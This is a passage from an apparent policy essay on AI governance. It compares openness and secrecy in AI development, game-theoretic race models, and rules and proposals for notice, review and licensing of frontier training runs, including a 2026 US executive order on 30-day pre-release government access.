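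But he gave no rate of decay, and there is little evidence of a steady decline. Many companies have developed successful products in secret for decades. The NSA probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attacking ciphers, years before academics published it.

A developer that picks its own reviewers can pick people who share its mistaken beliefs. The Institute's critics could reasonably have asked who would choose the trustworthy people. Bostrom observed that most groups probably consider themselves exceptionally altruistic and careful, whether or not they are. *Snowdenizing UFAI* derives from Yudkowsky's position the rule that exposing unsafe projects is good while exposing safer ones is bad. This rule has the same problem, because almost every team could use it to justify its own secrecy. Having an outside body appoint the reviewers would remove this objection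 without making the plan public.

Defenders of secrecy can reply that publication doesn't guarantee readers. The 58-day comment period on *Creating Friendly AI* left few recorded suggestions, even though anyone could read the draft. If readers do find a flaw, the developer can't withdraw the published design, and people who have copied it may not hear about the flaw or may not care. Bostrom added that openness encourages different teams to use the same code, so a control flaw that everyone overlooked might appear in all their systems at once.

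Hibbard's answer to misuse was that benign and competent people should build AI faster than malicious ones. He expected democratic governments to win such a race with an open design. As in 2003, he was counting on their large resources and on AI improving slowly. A waiting period weakens this answer because the benign team would have to wait for its reviewers while someone who ignored the rule used the published design.

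The comparison with cryptography also has limits. A cryptographer can publish a cipher and invite attacks because its security rests on a secret key, and nobody suffers if it fails before anyone uses it. But someone who reads an AI design could build and run the system, flaws included. Kantrowitz had met a version of this problem in missile defence, where an attacker might hide warheads among decoys. He wanted the decoy designs kept secret but the underlying science done in the open, in research programmes separate from the classified ones.

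The same division would preserve much of the value of Dai's argument. A developer could publish its definition of safety and the general form of its proof for anyone to challenge, and show the implementation only to a small group. But the public could check only whether the theory holds, and would have to trust the reviewers that the system follows it.

Supporters of total research transparency propose it as part of a deal that would let the United States and China each slow down without fear that the other will race ahead. METR's difficulties are good evidence that reviewers need more access, but not that one company could safely publish everything while its competitors kept racing. Planned Obsolescence acknowledged that full transparency would wipe out very valuable intellectual property and a large part of the United States' lead over China, and expected a more limited system of outside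 auditors instead.

### Different answers for different information

Bostrom separated the kinds of information a developer could reveal and reached different judgements about them, whereas both sides often discuss openness as if a developer had to reveal everything or nothing.

| Information | What outsiders gain | What could go wrong | Bostrom's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | They can study and improve the real system | Rivals catch up, and the leader can no longer afford to pause | Probably harmful near the end of a race, less so earlier |
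| Safety methods and risk analysis | Other teams can use the methods, and critics can correct them | The methods may reveal how the system works | Good, if little else leaks |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Governments and the public can prepare | Rivals may take more risks | Mixed |
| Values, goals and governance | They can supervise the project and may trust it more | Few dangers | Generally good |

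His worry about code went beyond pausing. Suppose a safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a long lead could accept the slower AI for a while, but one with close rivals could not.

He thought outside criticism would help safety more than performance, because it is easier to fool oneself about safety. A team that overestimates its model's abilities finds out when the model fails a task, but a team that overestimates its model's safety may not find out until there is an accident. Outsiders also have less to gain from the product, so they might put more of their effort into safety, which benefits everyone.

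If dangerous AI is still far away, most of what a team publishes today would have spread by the critical moment anyway. A project could therefore start open and close later, as the Singularity Institute did with its design in 2001. Some people favour openness as a promise that everyone will share in the benefits, but Bostrom noticed that a developer who can close at any time isn't really making that promise.

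For plan review, the table suggests two periods of different lengths. The public could take as long as it liked to read the goals, the safety methods and the conditions under which the developer would stop, without learning how to build the system. A few reviewers would examine the architecture and training methods in confidence. These two kinds of information can't always be separated. Bostrom argued that being able to pause matters because a control method might depend on the details of a particular system. A developer could hardly explain such a method without describing the system. Capability forecasts are even harder to place, and Bostrom's doubts about them came from a mathematical model.

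### A race in which knowledge can be dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

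A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, capability mostly decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety, but when µ is small, a team can easily make up for a lack of skill by being reckless.

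Armstrong and colleagues then looked for a Nash equilibrium under three conditions. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

1. **No information.** Teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and taking the win from a rival is worth *se*, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/*n*. The two balance when *s* = µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.
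2. **Private information.** Each team knows only its own capability. Stronger teams take more care, with *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1, and the strongest team always wins.
3. **Public information.** Every team knows every capability. The strongest team still wins, but its care now depends on Δ, its lead over the second team. It chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, up to 1. If it took any more care, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake.

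For example, a leader that is 0.2 ahead with enmity at 1 can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60 percent.

Averaged over all the capabilities that two teams might have, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | µ | No information | Private | Public |
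|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. Whether public or private information is safer depends on enmity and µ. At maximum enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is as dangerous as private knowledge when µ is 1 or less, and more dangerous when µ is above 1. At lower enmity, public knowledge is less dangerous than private when µ is small and more dangerous when µ is large.

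The reversal happens because teams take risks in different situations depending on what they know. With private information, the winner is reckless only if it is weak. That requires every team to be weak, which becomes very unlikely as µ grows. With public information, even a strong leader becomes reckless if the second team is close behind, and close races remain fairly common.

### Which assumptions carry the result

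*Racing to the Precipice* states in its abstract that danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. The lower half of the table shows that this is too broad for a disclosure period. The safest condition is also unattainable, because it requires teams not to know their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this described AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. A developer that can submit a training plan with a forecast of the model's abilities knows much more. The rule can only move developers from private to public information, and whether this is dangerous depends on enmity and µ.

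Capabilities are fixed in the model, so teams can't copy each other. Disclosure is dangerous there only because teams learn who is close behind, which would be true even if the disclosure contained no technical help. Copying would add to this danger. Published designs would probably bring the teams' capabilities closer together, which is similar to lowering µ, and would allow more teams to enter. With public information and enmity at 1, lowering µ from 4 to 2 raises the risk for two teams from 23 to 42 percent. Going from two teams to five at µ = 2 raises it to 67 percent.

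The model also has no reviewer, regulator or enforceable agreement, which is its most important omission for a disclosure period. If a regulator could hold every team to a safety level of at least 0.8, the chance of disaster could not exceed 20 percent, whatever the teams knew about one another. The regulator would need to see each team's plans to enforce this, but rival teams would not need to see them. That favours confidential disclosure of capabilities where enmity is high. However, Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy can undermine trust between teams and make agreements harder to reach.

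The model's implications for disclosing safety plans are less clear, because a plan can contain two different things. One is a method for making AI safe. If a team publishes a method that slows development less, every team can take more care without losing speed. The model omits this benefit because it treats safety only as something that slows teams down, so it gives no reason to keep safety methods secret.

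The other is a commitment to go slowly. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and the leader is 0.2 ahead. If neither commits to anything, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If the leader publicly binds itself to a safety level of 0.3, its rival can win with just under 0.1, and the risk rises to slightly more than 90 percent. If the leader binds itself to 0.6, the rival can win with just under 0.4, and the risk falls to slightly more than 60 percent. The leader loses the race in both cases, so it would not make either commitment voluntarily.

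When Larch publicly commits to waiting six months for its reviewers, it also tells every rival how long they have to overtake it, unless the rivals must wait too.

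## The case for notice before training begins

In 2023 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, accepted the idea of plan review but set no date for it. *Planning for AGI and beyond* described the company's approach to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI thought efforts like its own should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, but said only that independent review before training "may be important" at some point. It added that the most advanced developers might also need to agree to limit how fast they increased the computation used to create new models. It also wanted major governments to have insight into training runs above a certain scale.

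OpenAI did not say how anyone would recognise that point. It had reason to put off the question, because it expected to learn mostly by releasing models gradually and watching what happened. It noted that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which made planning "in a vacuum" very difficult. An outsider reading a training plan would have the same difficulty.

*OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compared OpenAI's statement to an oil company promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. The comparison seems fair for the sentence about training, because it let OpenAI decide when the promise would apply.

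### "That point is now"

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, replied within weeks with an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023). The letter quoted OpenAI's sentence and added, "We agree. That point is now." More than 31,000 people have signed it.

The institute then called for a general pause rather than a review. It asked all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not stop quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would then audit. The institute did not estimate how long an audit of a single project would take.

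The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, suggested measuring a model's power by the computation used to train it. The institute said that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, but also that the reforms it wanted would undoubtedly take longer than that. Its argument about rivals therefore supports a six-month pause but does not cover the longer time needed for the reforms.

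The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, dated September 2025, sets no fixed waiting period. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely. As with Hibbard's regulator in 2003, the wait would end when conditions were met.

### What an early warning is good for

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary promises called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess the risks of their models "before and during training" where appropriate, and to be open with the public about how they did this, unless openness would increase risk or reveal more commercial information than the benefit to society justified. They should still give the fuller details to trusted bodies such as their home governments.

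Belfield put these promises together in his January 2025 paper and asked what companies should disclose before a training run. He observed that, until recently, a government might first hear of a powerful new model from the company's blog. Officials who are always catching up may respond too late, or panic and clamp down too hard. With earlier notice, testers could reserve staff for the end of the run, and security agencies could help protect the data and computers from spies and saboteurs. Police, schools and job centres could also prepare for the model's release.

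He also expected notice to make companies more accountable. If Larch says in March that an outside group will have eight weeks to test its model, anyone can check in January whether the group got eight weeks. Governments also want to know that nobody in their territory is conducting a secret or dangerous training run.

Most of these benefits don't require Larch to wait. A tester who needs staff in December can manage with a warning on the day training starts in September. Schools and job centres care about the release date, which is later still. Time before the start matters mainly for choosing data and for security measures that have to be in place from the first day. Belfield's case is therefore stronger for notice than for a waiting period. He proposed no minimum lead time, so a company could send him everything on his list the evening before training began.

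Even a notice this late would have some value as a record. If Larch forecasts its model's abilities before the run, outsiders can later compare the forecast with the result and judge how well Larch understands its own methods. A forecast that Larch reveals only after testing is much weaker evidence, because Larch could have adjusted it to fit the results.

### Trade secrets and other costs

Belfield considered three objections to early disclosure: the burden on companies, the risk that the information would help attackers, and the loss of commercial secrets.

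He thought the burden would be small. Companies already plan and document frontier runs extensively, and they would need most of the information on his list to keep the promises they made in Seoul. Writing it up for outsiders would cost a small fraction of what the run costs.

He answered the second objection by proposing that only trusted bodies see the details of a company's security. He was less worried about revealing the location of the computers, because a cluster that draws a gigawatt is hard to hide from satellites and, he thought, would make economic sense only for frontier training. If publishing the location would still add to the danger, the company could give the full details only to the government.

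He saw little reason to hide who would test the model and for how long, since companies usually publish the testers' names after training. He also wanted companies to explain how they would watch for surprises during the run, as long as doing so didn't reveal weaknesses to attackers.

The commercial objection was harder to settle. Competitors could use the start and end dates to predict a release, the amount of computation to estimate costs, and a forecast of the model's abilities to judge how far ahead the company was. A description of the data might give away a valuable source or help copyright holders sue. For each of these four items, Belfield explained why the public would benefit and why the company might object. He said that somebody must weigh the benefit against the objection, but not which should prevail.

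These facts are also the most likely to influence a race. Belfield acknowledged that competitors might change their schedules to beat an announced date, which is the danger that Armstrong and colleagues modelled. Filing the facts confidentially with a government avoids most of that danger. Belfield added that publishing them or giving them to a government should not raise competition-law problems, but that rivals exchanging them privately might.

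The trade-secrets objection is therefore a good argument against publishing a whole training plan, but a much weaker one against letting a regulator read it. Companies would still have to trust the regulator to prevent leaks. And if only officials see the dates and forecasts, schools and job centres won't get the warning Belfield wanted them to have.

### The American duty to report planned runs

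The United States briefly required this kind of confidential disclosure. An executive order that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, *EO 14110* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing powerful general-purpose models or showed an intent to develop them. These companies had to report planned as well as current training, how they protected the training process, who held the trained parameters, and the results of safety tests.

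The order set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ computational operations (individual steps of arithmetic). For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The duty covered future training, but the threshold referred to any model that "was trained" with that much computation, which was a little odd. The order also did not specify how many days must pass between a report and the start of a training run.

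The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. On 11 September, it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024). A company would have to notify the bureau every quarter of any training run above 10²⁶ operations that it was conducting or planned to conduct within six months. The bureau would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. The company would have 14 days to complete a deficient filing and seven to clarify an answer.

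Suppose Larch's run is above the threshold. It was planned by 1 March 2027 and is due to begin on 1 September. Larch would report it on 15 April, 139 days before the start. If the bureau sent its questions that day, it would have the answers by 15 May, with 109 days left to study them. In general, a company that planned well ahead would give between three and six months' notice, depending on where the start date fell in the quarterly calendar.

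A late decision could mean no notice at all. If Larch decided on 16 April to start a different run in May, its next report would not be due until 15 July. The proposal also covered computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take less than twelve days at that theoretical speed, and about five weeks at a third of it. Larch could therefore start and finish the run between two reports, although it would have to report it afterwards. This would probably be rare for the largest models, which take months to plan.

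The proposal also did not require companies to wait before training. The six months was how far ahead a company had to look, and the company could start training while the bureau was still writing its questions. The bureau had no deadline for sending questions or finishing reading the answers, and no power to approve or refuse a run.

The bureau wanted the information partly for military reasons. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a law for ensuring that American industry can supply national defence, and wanted to know whether models were reliable and secure enough for defence use. It also wanted to know whether the government should act to stimulate their development. An agency considering this might respond to a training plan by asking the company to move faster.

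The paperwork would have been modest. The bureau estimated that all respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on it, and thought that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds. Split among 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about eight weeks of work for one person. The estimate supports Belfield's view of the burden, though it came from the agency that wanted the reports.

The proposal was still unfinished in November 2024, according to its entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's order. A new order in the Federal Register (2025) directed officials to review everything the government had done under the old one, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever obstructed American dominance in AI. It did not mention the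 reporting proposal by name, but the bureau does not appear to have finalised it. The revocation did not by itself cancel the government's powers under the Defense Production Act, so a later administration might be able to try again.

### Two weeks in Europe

The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model meets the Act's test for especially high capability, or after the developer knows that it will. The Act presumes that a model meets the test if its training uses more than 10²⁵ operations in total.

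According to the Act's preamble, developers can tell that a model will pass the threshold before they finish training it, because they allocate computing resources in advance. The notice can therefore be due before training ends, and even before it begins. If Larch knows on 1 March 2027 that its September run will pass the threshold, it has to notify the Commission by 15 March, 170 days before the run.

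But the two weeks are a deadline for sending the notice, and Larch can start training before they end. If it decides on the run the day before starting, the notice isn't due until almost two weeks into training. The hypothetical cluster from the American proposal would take about 28 hours at full speed to perform 10²⁵ operations, so the notice could arrive long after the run had finished.

Larch could also dispute when it "knew". In March it might have a plan but no contract for the chips, and in June a contract but no final decision from its board. A rule tied to a fixed event, such as reserving enough computing time to pass the threshold, would leave less to argue about.

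### From notice to permission

A few months before his paper on disclosure, Belfield (2024) proposed a stronger system in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He expected governments to begin with notice and add requirements as AI became more capable. The next step would be a risk assessment, perhaps in the form of a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Nuclear power plant operators have to make similar arguments. In time, regulators might have to approve each frontier run in advance, as they do with rocket launches and certain dangerous biological experiments. A run would go ahead only if they were satisfied that its risks were low enough.

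He thought this practical because so few organisations could do such runs. He expected regulation to concentrate on five to ten companies, each able to do one or two frontier runs a year, which implies five to twenty plans a year. A regulator could study that many plans closely.

A company might try to avoid review by training in secret. Belfield suggested that governments make access to large numbers of advanced chips conditional on compliance. Auditors could also send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A late response might mean the chip was being used for an undeclared run, and the auditors would not need to learn what it was computing.

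*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes an independent American agency that would license every training run above 10²⁵ operations. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4, a leading model from 2023, used about twice that amount and would have needed a licence. The applicant would submit a detailed plan for managing the risks of developing and releasing the model, including how to shut it down if the risks became unacceptable.

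The agency ControlAI proposes would also prohibit certain capabilities, including general intelligence above human level and the ability to improve other AI systems. To refuse a licence on those grounds, officials would have to predict from the plan what the model could do. How well anyone can make such predictions is a separate question. ControlAI doesn't say how long officials would have to decide.

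Permission to train a model might depend on its expected danger rather than on computation alone. In Avin's flowchart in *AI Regulation*, a developer first estimates the risk from the capabilities it expects the model to have. Training a very high-risk model would be a serious crime. For a high-risk model, the developer would need a licence from a national regulator or approval through a recognised peer-review process. It would then assess the risks itself, have an auditor review the assessment, and report to the regulator.

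This would spare a large but harmless project from the licensing process, but whether a project needs a license would depend largely on the developer's own forecast. A developer that underestimates its model, by mistake or on purpose, might never apply. Avin proposes that the regulator set the boundaries between risk categories in consultation with experts, which should at least limit how loosely developers can interpret them.

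A proposal on LessWrong would require advance permission only for the largest training runs. It sets two limits on computation. Above the lower limit, government or international inspectors would examine the model during training and could pause the run. Above the upper limit, training would be forbidden unless a supermajority of an international expert board found the safety case convincing and every participating government agreed, so any one of those governments could block a run indefinitely.

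The table compares these rules and proposals. The last column gives the outcome if the recipient of the plan never responds.

| Rule or proposal | Trigger | Content | Recipient | Lead time before training | Default if nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order, 2023 (revoked) | Model above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if mainly biological | Planned training, security, ownership, test results | US government | None set | Goes ahead |
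| US draft rule, 2024 (apparently never finalised) | Run above 10²⁶ within six months | Notice, then answers to questions | Commerce Department, in confidence | Three to six months if planned early, otherwise possibly none | Goes ahead |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations in total | Notice that the model meets the test or will | European Commission | None set; notice due two weeks after the developer knows | Goes ahead |
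| Belfield, 2025 paper | Frontier run | Dates, computation, data, forecast, monitoring, location, security, testers | Public or home government, depending on the item | None set | Goes ahead |
| Belfield, 2024 paper, final stage | Frontier run | Safety case, security, testing plans | Regulator | None set | Stays blocked |
| ControlAI | Run above 10²⁵ operations | Risk plan and shutdown procedures | New US agency | None set | Stays blocked |
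| Avin | High expected risk | Application for permission, then an audited risk assessment | National regulator or peer reviewers | None set | Stays blocked |
| LessWrong proposal | Run above the upper limit | Safety case | Expert board and governments | None set | Stays blocked |

None of them sets a fixed waiting period before training. The first four let the developer start whenever it likes, and the other four make it wait for approval. A fixed period would be a compromise, since reviewers would be guaranteed a minimum amount of time and the developer would know when it could start. Its supporters would still have to choose how many days it should last.

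### Plans that change during the run

A developer may change its plan after training starts. Suppose Larch adds a large set of biological data on 20 October, halfway through its run. Under the American proposal, it would report the change in its next quarterly notice, on 15 January. Training would have ended on 30 November, and by the time of the notice Larch's staff would have been using the model for five days.

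Shorter reporting intervals would help, but engineers adjust training constantly, and reporting every adjustment would give reviewers too much to read. Larch could instead set limits in its original notice, such as a maximum amount of computation, the kinds of data it will not use, and the test results that would make it stop. It could then make changes freely within those limits, but would have to notify reviewers and pause before going outside them. Belfield already asks the company to explain how it will monitor the run, which covers part of this.

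Limits can't deal with surprises in the model itself, so some proposals continue the review during training. Avin would have the developer train a small version first and submit it to outside testers. If that version behaved in unexpectedly risky ways, the developer would stop and warn the regulator. Otherwise the developer would train larger versions one at a time and have outsiders test each one. The LessWrong proposal would reserve a fixed share of the run's computation for inspectors' tests, and let the developer appeal if the inspectors paused the run.

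Notice before training is still useful with these checks in place, because inspectors need to know the developer's plan to recognise a departure from it. But the checks weaken the case for a long wait beforehand, because if outsiders can pause a run on its tenth day, they don't have to find every problem in advance.

### Training that stays below the threshold

*Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, also challenged the American proposal's use of computing thresholds. One weakness of these thresholds is that later stages of training can add important abilities while using less computation than the first. Developers first train a model on a huge body of data, then improve it through further training, often by rewarding successful answers.

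The bureau had partly anticipated this by defining training to include these later stages. But its threshold applied to a training run, and the bureau did not say clearly whether several stages count as one run. Suppose Larch uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for the first stage and 5 × 10²⁵ for the second. Neither stage exceeds 10²⁶, but together they use 1.3 × 10²⁶. A rule that counts total computation, as the European one does, would close this gap.

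The LessWrong proposal would also count the computation used to train any earlier model that generated some of the training data. If Larch had used data from an older model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the total would rise to 2.2 × 10²⁶. Developers could no longer avoid review by training a new model on the output of an old one, but they might have to trace the history of data they bought from someone else.

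Thresholds also become outdated as researchers find ways to get the same performance from less computation. Belfield admitted that his system would be much less attractive if such improvements became significant, or if developers could spread a run across many small sites. The LessWrong proposal would let an expert board lower the limits quickly after such a discovery, while otherwise raising them slightly every day. ControlAI would use tests of general intelligence alongside computation, but these tests require an existing model, so they could trigger a review only before the next stage of training.

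In Avin's flowchart, that next stage is a separate decision. Once the model has broad abilities, the developer chooses which fields it should specialise in, designs the training, and submits the design to an outside audit before starting. This catches a dangerous specialisation regardless of how much computing power it needs. It also requires many more reviews, because a developer can specialise one general model in dozens of ways. Some of these projects may take only days. A notice period of several months would fit easily into the preparation for one enormous run, but it would last far longer than many of these smaller projects.

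## The case for a short review of the finished model

Small training projects are easier to review once the model is finished. If Larch turns one general model into a dozen specialised ones, reviewers can test each version that Larch means to release, whether its training took three months or three days. Reviewers also have less to forecast. ControlAI's agency would have to judge from a plan whether a future model could improve other AI systems, but a tester who has the model can give it that task and observe how it performs.

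A plan that was accurate in March may also describe a weaker model than the one Larch has by January, after later stages of training. Reviewing the finished model makes confidential information easier to protect, because testers can find out what the model does without seeing the data or methods behind it. Supporters expect a review of one fixed model with a set list of tests to take only a few weeks, which a company can plan around. De Mooy (2026), a critic of the American scheme, accepts in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that reviewing models with strong hacking abilities before release is reasonable in principle. Governments have for decades reviewed other technologies with both civilian and military uses before their release.

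### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to create a classified benchmark for testing a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

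Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If so, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, under confidentiality and security rules, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early.

The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so the scheme would apparently not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking.

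The 30 days also end earlier than many descriptions of the order suggest. They run up to the date when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", a phrase that the order doesn't define, as the law firm Latham & Watkins pointed out in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) described the 30 days as access before public release.

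Suppose Larch plans to give its model to a few banks and power companies on 4 March 2028 and to the public on 3 April. The government could have it from 3 February, 60 days before the public, but Larch's own staff would already have been using it for 24 days.

Another part of the order helps explain the interest in partners. It directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also sets up a clearinghouse to find software weaknesses and coordinate repairs. Early access can therefore give defenders a head start and let the government test the model. These uses may need very different amounts of time. Officials could perhaps finish a benchmark in a week, while many hospitals might still not have installed the patches months later.

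Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using its framework to create a mandatory licence or approval. It doesn't specify what happens on day 31. The natural reading is that the developer can go ahead, since it never needed permission. But the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so if a review ran on to day 45, Larch could not use the order to end it. Agencies also keep their powers under other laws, which an official could try to use to hold the model back.

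The order is equally vague about when the period starts. Larch can't work out for itself whether its model is covered, because the benchmark is secret. If it submits the model on 3 February and the NSA takes ten days to decide whether it's covered, it's unclear whether those ten days count towards the 30.

### How 90 days became 30

The government was already testing models by then. The Commerce Department's AI centre had made testing agreements with developers in May 2026. Axios' *Scoop: 60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) reported on 18 May that more than 60 of Trump's allies, including Steve Bannon, had urged him to go much further by testing and approving the most powerful models before release.

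A day later the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI on a planned order. Trump could have signed it that Thursday, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026). He declined, saying he didn't want the federal government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

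Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* noted that the draft Trump walked away from gave the government 90 days. Officials cut that to 30 days in less than two weeks. The scheme was voluntary in both versions.

The order gives no reason for choosing 30 days, and the reports of the draft give none for 90. Trump's concern about delay explains why the number fell, but it isn't evidence of how long a test takes. If 90 days was the agencies' estimate of the time they needed, they now have a third of it, but if it was only a starting point for negotiation, it is weak evidence of how much time they need.

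Thirty days is also the order's deadline for five other tasks, including securing military computers and checking whether any grant money is available, so the figure may just be a habit of people who draft orders. A more favourable explanation is experience. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that people expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way, and officials may have learned from those how long a test takes. They haven't published any record of how long those evaluations took.

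In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also proposed a review of up to 30 days. His proposal is weak support for that length, because the order had been public for a month and he could have taken the figure from it.

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. On 4 August they went over it with a handful of companies and told them it would stay private, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. Outsiders know of its contents only through people familiar with that meeting.

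The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30 days, the models would be kept in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several agencies would review them, with no single office in charge.

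These precautions address one fear about early access, that a spy or a careless official might leak the model. But a tester who has to work in a secure room and log each session will probably run fewer experiments in 30 days than one who can use the model at a desk.

Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that officials asked companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, rather than versions from partway through training. This fits the argument for reviewing the finished model, which is that testers examine the same abilities and safeguards customers will get, and Larch can't claim afterwards that the tested version was out of date.

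But a launch-ready model comes with a launch date. If the testers find a serious fault on day 25, Larch must fix it in five days or disappoint customers and investors who expect the product. It will be tempted to add a filter when fixing the fault requires more training. Officials could have asked for an early version as well, found the worst problems sooner, and used the 30 days to check the repairs. The order would allow part of this, since it lets developers ask about models still under development.

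### Why open-weight models are exempt

The framework leaves out open-weight models and explicitly doesn't restrict them after release. This looks backwards for a pre-release review, because an open-weight release is the only kind a developer can't undo.

The White House had not explained the exemption when Tech Brew considered the likely reasons for it. One is that anyone can download open weights and remove the safeguards, so reviewing them is fairly pointless. This is a good reason to change what the testers look for. They could remove the safeguards themselves, measure what the model can do without them, and warn hospitals and banks before the release.

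Tech Brew thought a commercial motive was more likely. The government wants American companies to build more open models to compete with cheap and increasingly capable Chinese ones, and an exemption might encourage those companies. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had said the administration was "extremely interested" in ways to build American open source.

A voluntary American review wouldn't cover the Chinese models in any case. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen, two advanced Chinese open models (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Another source said it depended on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which China doesn't care about. That reason doesn't apply to American open-weight developers, who do care about their government's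 goodwill. According to Mitchell's *SCOOP: Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026), officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open models.

### Anthropic, GPT-5.6 and Astra

The government's strongest intervention that summer was an export-control order issued outside the framework. It shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days by De Mooy's count, or 18 by other accounts. Customers already using the models discovered without warning that the government could switch off an important supplier, and the government had published no criteria for when it would let the supplier back.

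The wait began after release, so this was not a disclosure period. But it probably affects how companies read "voluntary", because a developer deciding whether to submit its next model knows that officials have another way to stop it.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the next model to face an advance review, though the framework didn't exist yet. On 24 June Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government wanted the model released first to a short list of trusted partners. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The request followed talks with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office, and was apparently the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

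The restricted release lasted two weeks. That is well under 30 days, but the two aren't really comparable, since some customers had the model throughout. A staged release has an advantage over a sealed review, because early customers may run into problems that no tester thought of, while far fewer people are exposed to them than in a full release. But here the government chose the customers under no published standard, so outsiders couldn't tell why the roughly 100 organisations on the approved list by early August were there and others weren't. De Mooy also found no definition of when the review period started, what justified extending it or what happened when it ran out.

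OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, when the framework was complete. Altman said OpenAI had submitted the model for review and called the process "productive", according to CBS News. He also thought working closely with the safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would become more important as models grew more capable.

Outsiders can learn little from this about whether 30 days is enough. Companies and officials don't have to publish the results of a review, or even reveal that one took place. Altman could have used the same word whether the testers had found a grave flaw in three days or had used the whole month and found nothing. To judge the length, outsiders would need to know at least when the testers got the model, how much they had tested by the end, and what OpenAI changed.

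### Discretion without published criteria

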